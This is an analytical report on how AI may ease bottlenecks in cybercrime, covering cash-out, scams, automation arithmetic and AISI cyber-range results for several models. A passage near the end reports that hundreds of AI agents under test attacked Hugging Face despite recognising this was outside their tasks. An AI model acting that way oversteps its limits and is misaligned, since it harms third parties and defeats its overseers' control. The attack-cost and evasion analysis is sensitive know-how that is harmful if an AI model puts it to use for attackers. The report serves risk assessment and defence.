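The best-known argument that cash-out limits fraud comes from *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), by the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley. When a thief uses a stolen password to empty an account, American rules require the bank to refund the customer, and the bank can usually reverse the transfer. The thief therefore needs a money mule, who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule bears the loss. Florêncio and Herley concluded that mules, not stolen passwords, are the bottleneck.

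The networking company Cisco estimated in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen accounts for every one that mules could empty. If that was even roughly right, AI that doubled the number of stolen passwords would have raised the ratio to 20,000 to one without making thieves any more money. This is almost a pure example of the Leontief case. But the estimate was rough, and the argument depends on transfers being reversible, so it is weak evidence about crimes in which the victim pays by an irreversible method.

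Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for weak points in the business of selling goods through spam. For *Click Trajectories*, they collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion web links, traced the websites and servers behind those links, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks processed the payments. Three banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software in the study. A spammer could replace a blocked web address cheaply, but finding another bank that would accept the business was slow and expensive.

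The study identified a step that the sellers could not easily replace. It did not measure whether payment processing was limiting their sales, and the three banks may have had plenty of spare capacity. A step can be a good place for defenders to intervene even if it is not what currently limits criminals. If AI increased the amount of spam, sellers might earn more until someone put pressure on the banks.

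Cash-out also gets little attention in assessments of AI. The Institute notes that Google DeepMind's much more detailed analysis of the attack chain, which drew on over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, leaves out skills such as money laundering. A study that stops once the attacker has the data could find large uplift but miss the step that determines whether the crime makes money.

### What criminals on forums have gained

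If AI had removed the main obstacles to cybercrime, the criminals using it would probably be telling each other about it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for such talk in an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used keywords to find 97,895 discussion threads about AI that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers read and coded about 3,200 of them. One of the two also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

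The researchers found little sign of disruption. Beginners still relied on ready-made scripts, which worked better for them than code they struggled to get from a chatbot. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on generic software tasks, and many of the successes they described came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw. Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted a lot of interest, but users rarely described doing anything useful with them. The developers of one such product admitted it was only an unrestricted version of a freely available model.

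AI made more difference to schemes that criminals had already automated, such as filling websites with junk articles to earn advertising money. Even there, it brought diminishing returns. Users blamed falling income partly on Google's AI summaries, which keep readers from visiting websites, and responded by publishing still more. Many also had to edit the text by hand so that search engines would not penalise it.

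Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. From January on, many forum members began using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. But newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. In a typical 2026 thread, someone announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it. AI had made the software step easier for these people, but they were still stuck at the next one.

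The study covers ordinary forum users and leaves out state hackers and organised crime groups. People who make money with AI also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone with a working method could gain status by showing it, or sell it, as forum members have done with earlier tools. This argument is reasonable for low-level crime but applies much less to professional gangs, and Anthropic's cases suggest that some of those gangs have gained a good deal from AI.

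### Hiring someone to do the missing step

A gang does not have to be good at every step if it can pay others to do the steps it is bad at. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hacking tools found it more profitable to run the tools for their customers as a paid service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into systems and selling the access, while others rent out networks of hijacked machines. In such a market, a gang is limited less by its own weakest skill than by the price and supply of specialists.

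AI can raise the amount a gang is willing to pay a launderer. Suppose each success brings in $50,000 and the members value their time at $30 an hour, as before. Without AI, a success costs them about $46,800 in labour, so they could pay a launderer at most $3,200 before losing money. With AI's modest gains at each step, their labour costs about $15,600, so they could pay up to $34,400. Gans and Goldfarb find a similar effect among legitimate workers, whose income can rise under partial automation because their remaining tasks become more valuable.

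The launderer may therefore be the first to profit when AI improves the other steps. If only one gang has AI, it can outbid the rest for the launderer's time, and the total number of crimes that pay off need not change. If every gang has it, they bid against each other until the higher fees attract more launderers. This loosens the limit over time, though perhaps slowly, since laundering requires trust and carries a risk of prison.

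Hughes and colleagues call a hypothetical, extreme version of this future the "Stand-Alone Complex". In it, someone packages the services of a whole criminal gang into software that one person can run. Even then, the researchers expect people to remain necessary and gangs to compete harder for infected machines, servers and payment services.

### Getting paid without a mule

Extortion paid in cryptocurrency avoids the problem that Florêncio and Herley identified. The victim sends the money, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The Golden Gate Institute therefore does not consider cryptocurrency payment a bottleneck in denial-of-service extortion. The criminals may still need to exchange the currency for ordinary money, which can expose them to investigators, but they no longer need a mule for every few thousand dollars.

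Persuading the victim to pay may then become the hard part. One group of ShinyHunters affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay a ransom. The invented gang fails at this step half the time. AI may help with the negotiation, but a company that has good backups, or that does not believe a thief will delete stolen data, has reason to refuse even a well-written demand.

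Criminals can also sell what they steal and leave cash-out to the buyer. A French-speaking operator in the same network ran an online shop for stolen card records and used Claude to work on it. Another attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies' bug-bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws, after breaking into and extorting the same companies. In these cases AI helped with the theft, the shop or both, while the money came through existing channels.

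There is little data on the use of AI in laundering itself. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI services that automate cash-out, and almost no discussion of using AI agents for the logistics of crime. The researchers had expected a market, or at least some shared guides, to have appeared by then, based on how these communities had behaved in the past. They also list cash-out among the dull logistical tasks that many criminal businesses have to automate to grow. The Golden Gate Institute thinks AI agents could handle transfers of funds, but that negotiating the sale of stolen data would take an AI with roughly the abilities of a human expert. Professional launderers may be using AI out of sight of the forums. For now, there is less evidence that AI has eased this bottleneck than that criminals have found ways around it.

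### When the bottleneck is conversation

Some frauds are limited by the time it takes to talk to victims. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) uses this limit to explain why some scam emails are so implausible. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but someone has to answer each reply, and most people who reply will eventually see through the scam. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the scammer has fewer conversations and a larger share of them are with people who will pay.

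AI changes this calculation by making conversations cheaper. In the invented example below, each victim who pays loses $1,000, and a conversation costs $20 if a person conducts it and $1 if AI does.

| First email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $1 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | −$10,000 | $9,000 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | $4,000 | $4,950 |

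Only the absurd email makes money with human labour. With AI, the plausible one earns nearly twice as much, so the scammer switches to it and the number of victims doubles from five to ten. The additional five are people the absurd story used to put off. Advice to watch for clumsy or ridiculous messages would become less useful.

An experiment from late 2025 suggests that AI can do this work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with someone over weeks before steering them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations and estimated that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that AI could take over. In a week-long comparison, participants who did not know which partner was an AI trusted the AI agent more than the human operators and complied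 with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the humans' requests. The experiment did not take anyone's money, so it tested the conversation but not the later steps.

The AI personas in the dating-app network that Anthropic found sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If one person could write 500 messages a day, matching that would take about 340 people working every day. The studio did not need a separate way to cash out, because users bought coins inside the apps to keep chatting. However, this made the business depend on app stores and payment processors, much as the spammers had depended on a few banks. The studio worked to hide its payment arrangements from the stores' reviewers.

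Forum users describe a limit that remains even when AI makes conversation easy. Some said that potential victims had become warier of automated messages, and that others now went to chatbots openly for romance. A few advised charging more for contact with a real person, which had become scarce. These are anecdotes from people with something to sell, but they fit the Institute's second condition, that fewer people may fall for an approach once AI makes it common.

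The dating-app studio still needed people for live video calls, but these may not remain a barrier either. In early 2025, a forum user who sold sexual content under an invented identity claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to make live video calls with a synthetic face.

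## The case that full automation is the line that matters

The dating-app studio had to hire a person for every live video call, and most attacks still need someone's time at some step. Some researchers think this need for human time is the main limit on the number of attacks. If they are right, attacks will increase most when AI takes over the last steps that people still do.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes cyberattacks as "tactically fast but operationally slow". The malicious code runs at machine speed, but a sophisticated operation can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour. Withers accepts that partial automation already makes attackers somewhat more productive, but he expects a much larger effect from "automation of the last remaining, most challenging steps". Those steps will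 be automated at different times for different attacks and targets, so full automation will not arrive on a single date.

Withers's main concern is war. A state that wants to disable an enemy's power grid on a particular day has to break in long beforehand and keep its access, often to targets it turns out not to need. He thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI cut the preparation time enough, a state could decide on such an attack at short notice, and the fighting could escalate faster than diplomats could respond.

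Removing the last person from an operation could make an intrusion harder to detect, an advantage that partial automation doesn't offer. Intruders usually stay in contact with the software they have planted, and defenders look for that traffic. After Russian hackers compromised SolarWinds' Orion software, defenders found and redirected the hackers' communications, which was central to measuring the breach and stopping its spread. An AI system that could make its own decisions inside a network would need much less contact. But the most capable models run in data centres, so an agent that depends on one still has to send messages out of the victim's network. Only a model small enough to run on the victim's own machines would avoid this.

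Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply the argument to ordinary companies, contending that attackers run out of skilled people long before they run out of vulnerable targets. The British government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Meanwhile, well-paid software jobs draw away potential attackers, and the ransomware group Conti advertised for trained staff. Murphy and Stone conclude that advanced AI "removes the human bottleneck on launching attacks", because an attacker can hand control of the operation to it.

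The shortage of attackers is an inference from the large number of weak companies that nobody has attacked. Some of those companies may be safe because robbing them would be unprofitable, or because criminals fear arrest. Murphy and Stone accept that both reasons contribute, and automation would not completely remove either.

### The arithmetic of human hours

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the human work in each attack. The people involved then spend only 1 − a as long on each one, so in the same number of hours they can run 1 ÷ (1 − a) times as many. The invented gang has 400 hours a month and used to spend 100 on each attempt, which gives:

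attempts per month = 400 ÷ (100 × (1 − a)) = 4 ÷ (1 − a)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which states that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. The version here assumes that the AI's share of the work causes no delays, because many copies of the AI can run at once.

| Share of work automated | Human hours per attempt | Attempts a month | Successes a month at 6.4% |
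|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 1 | 400 | 26 |

Automating the first 80% of the work adds 16 attempts a month. The next 10% adds 20, and the 9% after that adds 360. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the gang's attempts, from 200 to 400, while going from 0% to 1% adds one attempt every two years. At 100% the formula stops applying, because human time no longer limits the number of attempts.

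Even if automation cut the gang's success rate to a tenth of its previous level, 400 attempts a month would still bring 2.6 successes, ten times as many as before. Withers similarly argues that an attacker can often tolerate a failure, whereas a company whose automated defences malfunction may shut down its own business. But the gang would also fail more than 397 times a month, and each failure could give investigators a lead.

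The formula counts average hours per attempt, so the effect of leaving one step to a person depends on where that step comes in the chain. If a person spends ten hours choosing each target and AI does everything else, the gang can make 40 attempts a month. If the person instead handles only cash-out, which also takes ten hours, the gang can make 500, because only 8% of attempts get that far and the average falls to 0.8 hours per attempt. This calculation drops the earlier simplification that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. By this reckoning, a person who picks each target limits the number of attacks far more than one who handles the money. In Anthropic's cases, people mostly kept both jobs.

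Even choosing targets can be quick if the operator does it in bulk. Murphy and Stone worry most about events that make many targets available at once, such as when someone publishes a large batch of stolen passwords or finds a flaw in a widely used product. A single decision to attack every company with that flaw could keep an automated system busy for weeks.

### What would limit attacks next

Once people's time no longer limits the operation, the cost of computing may. Suppose each attempt uses $200 of computing. At a success rate of 6.4%, the gang spends $3,125 on computing per success, so it loses money on victims who would pay less than that. At 99% automation, the members' own time costs only about $470 per success, so computing is the larger expense and determines which victims are worth attacking.

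This limit may not hold for long. According to Withers, the price of using AI at any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. At that rate, the $3,125 would be about $310 a year later. But the newest models remain expensive, and many do better the longer they run, so an attacker can always spend more for better results. Withers thinks high running costs would favour attackers, who can concentrate their spending on one part of a network while defenders have to examine all of it. Some attackers, like the French-speaking activist who used other people's access keys, do not pay for computing at all.

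Criminals could also run short of targets, since companies tend to spend much more on security after an attack. Murphy and Stone expect this response to be slow, because security staff are already scarce and old systems take years to replace. The credit agency Equifax had spent two years trying to modernise its security when hackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans in 2017. A shortage of targets might therefore stop the growth in attacks only after a great deal of damage.

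Cash-out would limit criminals sooner, but it would not necessarily protect their victims. The WannaCry program of 2017 spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, yet its creators collected only about $250,000, at most a little over a dollar per computer. A gang that wanted money would have given up, but an attacker who wants to cause disruption does not need to be paid. Murphy and Stone note that WannaCry's purpose is still unclear.

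### Why handing over a run of steps can pay

Much of the human work that remains under partial automation is checking. Demirer and colleagues built their theory of automation around this, but they were modeling firms, so applying it to criminals is only an analogy.

In the model, a person either does a step by hand or gives it to AI and checks the result, repeating the process until the result is right. If AI does several adjacent steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. The expected human time for the whole run is:

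t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here t is the time to request and check the final result once, and each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. A longer run fails more often, but it saves all the work and checking between steps.

The paper gives an example with three steps. Times are in arbitrary units.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Best choice for this step alone |
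|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm picks the better option for each step separately, the total is 35.4 units. If it gives all three steps to AI, the total is 15.6 units. The whole run then succeeds only 26% of the time and needs about four tries, but each try takes 4 units to check. A person is clearly better than the AI at step 2, but putting one there would break up the run. Someone would then have to do step 1 by hand or check it separately, and either takes 25 units.

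A network intrusion resembles this example in that an intruder can often tell quickly whether the final step worked. But in the model, a failed try only takes up the time spent checking it, while a real victim who notices the first try may block the next three. The model also treats AI as free to run, so it leaves out the computing that the extra tries would use.

Demirer and colleagues also show why better AI can bring small gains for a long time and then a large one. Another of their examples has two steps, one easy for AI and one hard, and AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm does both steps by hand, which takes 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it gives AI the easy step, and the total falls slowly to about 10.3. Above 0.92, AI is reliable enough to do both steps with one check at the end, and the total drops to 4 as quality approaches 1, which is a larger saving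 than all the earlier improvement brought.

If crime works in a similar way, past gains are a poor guide to future ones. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made little difference to most users of criminal forums, but their finding does not rule out a sudden jump once AI becomes reliable enough to string more steps together. The model does not measure how close any real crime is to such a jump. It also includes a person who checks the result at the end of every run, so the large gains come before the work is fully automated. This is better evidence that long automated runs matter than that the line should be drawn at the last human step.

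### Doing without accomplices

When one worker passes unfinished work to another, somebody has to explain what has been done and what comes next. Demirer and colleagues count this hand-off as a drawback of dividing work among several people. Criminals also have to trust the person they hand work to. A gang has to find its accomplices and pay them, and any of them might get caught, inform on the others or disappear with the money. Suppose each accomplice has a 5% chance of exposing the gang in a given year. With ten accomplices, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%.

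The fullest versions of this argument concern governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate. Very advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to a single leader, and could develop weapons without workers who might alert the public. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users but not designed to obey the law, and warns that they may follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees would. Both works are about systems much more advanced than those available in 2025.

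A gang that replaced its members with AI would gain less from the AI's obedience, since its members have already agreed to break the law, than from having fewer people who could talk to the police. It might also leave less evidence. Murphy and Stone explain that investigators identify attackers partly by human habits, such as the hours they work, how they name files and which tools they reuse. An AI system can work around the clock, write new tools and reveal nothing about its operator, whose identity it may not have been given. Murphy and Stone expect more people to risk an attack as a result.

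But using AI can also expose criminals. Anthropic could reconstruct the operations in its September report largely because the attackers had used its models, and it could also close their accounts. Criminals can avoid this by running a freely downloadable model on their own machines, though such models are usually less capable. O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings, which would make AI even less dependable for criminals.

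AI might also recruit accomplices instead of replacing them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could soon plan a crime and hire people for the parts that need particular skills. The operator would never have to meet these people, and the agent could tell each of them only what they needed to know. This would protect the operator from many of the people most likely to give evidence, even though the crime would not be automated end to end.

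### Attacks that nobody ordered

Uplift requires a human attacker. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) separates agents that people build for crime from unlawful behaviour that nobody planned, such as collusion between pricing programs. Uplift can still measure the danger of the purpose-built agents, even if they do all the work, because someone is using them to do more harm than that person could without them. When nobody intends a crime, there is no attacker whose baseline an evaluator could measure.

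In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, with no criminal directing them. About 700 agents took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

No study of how much these models help criminals would have measured that risk. Difficulty cashing out would not have prevented the attack either, because nobody was trying to make money from it. The attack is a strong reason to watch autonomy, but that reason is separate from the argument about human hours, and it does not show how many more attacks a criminal could run with the same models.

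### How much of the harm comes earlier

Critics of the automation view can argue from its own formula. At 80% automation, the gang already makes five times as many attempts. If AI also makes each step 1.2 times as likely to succeed, as in the earlier example, the gang's successes rise about fifteenfold while people still do a fifth of the work. Automating the last few per cent brings a larger increase only if nothing else limits the gang. Suppose its launderers can handle only two payments a month. At a 6.4% success rate, the gang reaches that limit when it has automated 87% of the work, and automating the rest does not increase the number of crimes that pay.

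Partial automation also causes harm sooner than full automation. In September 2025, Withers called an "autonomous hacker" speculative, and OpenAI's newest models at the time could solve only one of the company's cyber range exercises, and not every time. The prospect became less remote within two months, when Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which AI had done most of the work. Yet a person directed every stage of the breach of Mexican government agencies. Anyone who waited for full automation before treating AI as a serious threat would have dismissed that breach.

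Another objection is that automation is not new. Self-spreading worms have attacked computers without human help since the 1980s, and ordinary software can scan most of the internet for a particular kind of system in minutes. Withers cites an estimate that by 2018 up to 94% of newly discovered malicious programs could change their own code to avoid detection. An AI agent that did these jobs unaided would be highly autonomous but would save an attacker almost no time, because scripts already do them. The share a in the formula includes only work that people still have to do.

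Autonomy adds more when each victim requires a different attack. WannaCry depended on one flaw in Microsoft Windows, which Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so updated computers were safe. An AI system that could study each network and find a separate way into it would not need its victims to share an unrepaired flaw. Until recently, only skilled people could do that work.

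## Testing steps one by one and testing the whole chain

Evaluators can measure how much of that work AI can now do by testing a model on single steps and combining the scores, or by giving it a whole simulated attack and seeing whether it finishes. Single-step tests are cheaper and show which steps are hard, while whole-chain tests show whether a model can complete the steps in sequence. The three views depend on different results. If small gains multiply along the chain, single-step scores ought to predict how a whole attack turns out. People who think one step sets the limit need tests that identify that step, and only complete runs can show whether a model has reached full automation.

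### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks by asking how much work and expertise attacks take. They think the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could make it easy to carry out stages that used to take months of work or rare expertise.

The researchers chose which attacks to study by analysing more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of past breaches. The attempts show where attackers wanted help, but not whether the help worked. The researchers chose seven typical chains: phishing, malicious software, denial of service, intercepting other people's traffic, attacks through previously unknown flaws, and two common ways of attacking websites. They compare these to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Pricing the same attacks again as AI improves would show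 which ones were getting cheaper.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts then priced 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including SolarWinds, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage, they estimated the working days and money that a typical Google security expert would need without AI. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total.

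| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Preparing the malicious files was the most expensive stage, but took only about a third of the cost. If AI made it free, an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks (1 ÷ 0.64). If reconnaissance were free too, the attacker could afford 2.2 times as many. By this measure, most attacks have two or three bottlenecks, so help with only one has a modest effect.

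A step can be hard even if it costs little. The invented gang might spend almost nothing on a ransom demand and still have half its victims refuse to pay. All 13 attacks succeeded, so they provide little evidence of where most attackers fail. The researchers also chose attacks for the severity of the harm, and several were carried out by governments that didn't need to make money. The analysis ends at actions on objectives, so it doesn't estimate the cost of cashing out.

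Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, each aimed at one or more of the bottleneck skills. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and writing malicious software (30%), and worst at reconnaissance (11%) and exploiting flaws (6%). Many failures came from small mistakes in the commands or from repeating a generic approach that had already failed. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

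However, the method requires estimates of how much AI saves at each stage, and most of the published results are solve rates from tests in which nobody worked alongside the model. A solve rate doesn't measure savings, because a model that solves 40% of the challenges in some skill might save a beginner weeks of work but save an expert no time.

### From test scores to expected harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, tries to get from single-step scores to harm in dollars. It covers nine kinds of attack and multiplies four factors for each:

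expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from a further multiplication, with one number for each tactic the attack requires.

The researchers first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine security experts answered for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and answered again. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers had language models answer as experts would, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones. They then combined the estimates using the kind of random simulation described earlier.

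Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the total without it. Each total is the product of two of the four factors, the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. Suppose 100 gangs like the invented one each make four attempts a month. AI draws in 20 more gangs and lets all of them make eight attempts a month. Volume uplift is then (120 × 8) ÷ (100 × 4), or 2.4. If AI also triples the chance of success, the number of successful attacks rises about sevenfold, provided the newcomers are as good as the rest.

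For seven of the nine kinds of attack, estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The three tactics that gained most were getting in, running malicious code, and doing the final damage. These results fit the view that help at many steps adds up, but they can't confirm it, because the model is designed to multiply the steps.

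The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success, and the case for watching automation depends on the number of attempts. In the example, volume uplift is 2.4 if an expert expects eight attempts a month and 6 if an expert expects 20. The simulated experts usually predicted less uplift than the human ones, and with more confidence.

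Errors in the estimates for single steps also multiply. Someone who overestimates the chance of success at each of the gang's six steps by a tenth will overestimate its overall success rate by 77%. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now solve about 93% of Cybench. Cybench scores can therefore no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

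### A network with 32 steps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. AISI thinks a person would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version of the same model finished 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

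Both networks were small, and the model started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, there was no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI still listed these gaps in July. A finished run is therefore evidence about the middle of an attack, but not about getting in, hiding from a security team or collecting any money.

If the steps are independent and equally hard, the reliability of each one follows from the share of runs that finish:

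reliability per step = (share of runs finished)^(1 ÷ number of steps)

The Last Ones has 32 steps, so a 30% completion rate implies an average success rate of 96.3% per step (0.3^(1/32)), and a 60% completion rate implies 98.4% (0.6^(1/32)). An improvement of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the completion rate. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, as supporters of the automation view would expect.

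The per-step figure depends heavily on how the evaluators count steps. On the industrial range, success in 3 of 10 runs over seven steps gives only 84.2% per step. Each of those seven steps may contain several that AISI would count separately on the other range, so the lower figure does not show that the model is worse at industrial systems.

Ten runs is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 26% to 88% after 6 successes in 10, and 7% to 65% after 3 in 10. The increase from three to six could be luck, though the first completions of the industrial range suggest that the newer version was better. AISI reported that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, finished 3 of 10 runs, while OpenAI reported 2 of 10.

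Some of the 32 steps are probably much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, completed 16 steps on average. If every step were equally hard, a model with that average would finish about 22% of its runs, but Opus 4.6 finished none of ten. Chance alone would produce that result about 9% of the time, so this is only a hint. But it agrees with the range's designers, who, as Anterola and colleagues note, identified moving between machines and taking data out as the bottlenecks.

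Single-step scores predicted too few finished runs in April and too many in May. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, each of which tests one skill. If it had completed each of the chain's 32 steps independently at that rate, it would have finished about one run in 24,000, but it finished three in ten. Most steps of a real chain are evidently easier than an expert challenge, and a model can retry a step. In May, the newer version solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks every time, even with a tight limit on computing, yet failed four of ten runs on the full network. Solving every separate task did not guarantee that the model could find the right tasks and do them in a workable order.

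### A hardened network falls

AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant an attack route. They expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

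On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). That is close to the $200 of computing per attempt in the earlier example.

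Zero Energy has no planned route and therefore no list of steps, so the per-step arithmetic does not apply to it. The models formed theories about the network, tested them and built tools as they went. A test of prepared single steps would have missed much of this work, since nobody knew beforehand which steps the attack would need.

AISI itself stresses that the result has limits. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alarms, and some standard Windows defences were off for technical reasons. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or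 evade a capable security team. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, because more computing, better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools) or a person steering the model might improve performance. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Evading defenders may now be the step that AI does worst. In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, evasion was the best skill and exploiting flaws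 the worst. The scores are not comparable because the two sets of challenges differ, but the order of the skills has reversed, so defenders who still relied on the 2025 ranking would focus on the wrong step.

AISI did not measure how much these models would help a person, but the earlier four-step example gives some idea. When the AI was good at two steps, people who were good at the other two gained most. If it had a 90% chance of success at each of the four, a beginner's overall success rate would rise from 0.01% to 66%, the same as an expert's. Skill would matter much less at the steps that Zero Energy tests, but it would still matter for getting in, evading a security team and getting paid.

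### Why one method gives 0.084 and the other 0.60

Anterola and colleagues had both stage-by-stage and whole-chain evidence for attacks on large companies. They multiplied the success probabilities for each stage from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and got an overall success rate of 0.084. On AISI's 32-step cyber range, Mythos Preview's success rate was 0.60. They describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

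The two numbers do not cover the same stages, though. The range starts after the attacker has got in and stops before anyone pays.

| Stage | Estimated chance | Does the range test it? | Chance with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 1.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Getting in | 0.60 | No | – |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.70 | Yes | 0.91 |
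| Moving through the network | 0.65 | Yes | 0.88 |
| Gathering data | 0.90 | Yes | 0.99 |
| Taking the data out | 0.85 | Yes | 0.98 |
| Doing damage or getting paid | 0.80 | No | – |
| All stages | 0.084 | | |
| Stages in the range | 0.17 | | 0.58 |

Leaving out the two stages that the range doesn't test raises the estimate from 0.084 to 0.17 and shrinks the gap from about sevenfold to about 3.5-fold.

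Retries could account for the rest. If an attacker gets a second, independent try at each stage in the range, the estimate rises from 0.17 to 0.58, almost exactly what AISI observed. This does not prove that retries are the explanation, but it shows that the numbers are compatible if failure has no consequences. That is the case on an undefended range, where a model can try again until its computing budget runs out. In a company with a good security team, defenders might stop the attack after the first failure.

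The stage estimates also describe a different crime, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, and the researchers made them before Mythos Preview existed. Anterola and colleagues treat the result as a placeholder. When they varied the chances of success at the range's two bottlenecks, moving through the network and taking data out, the total stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12, so no plausible change to those two stages would close the gap.

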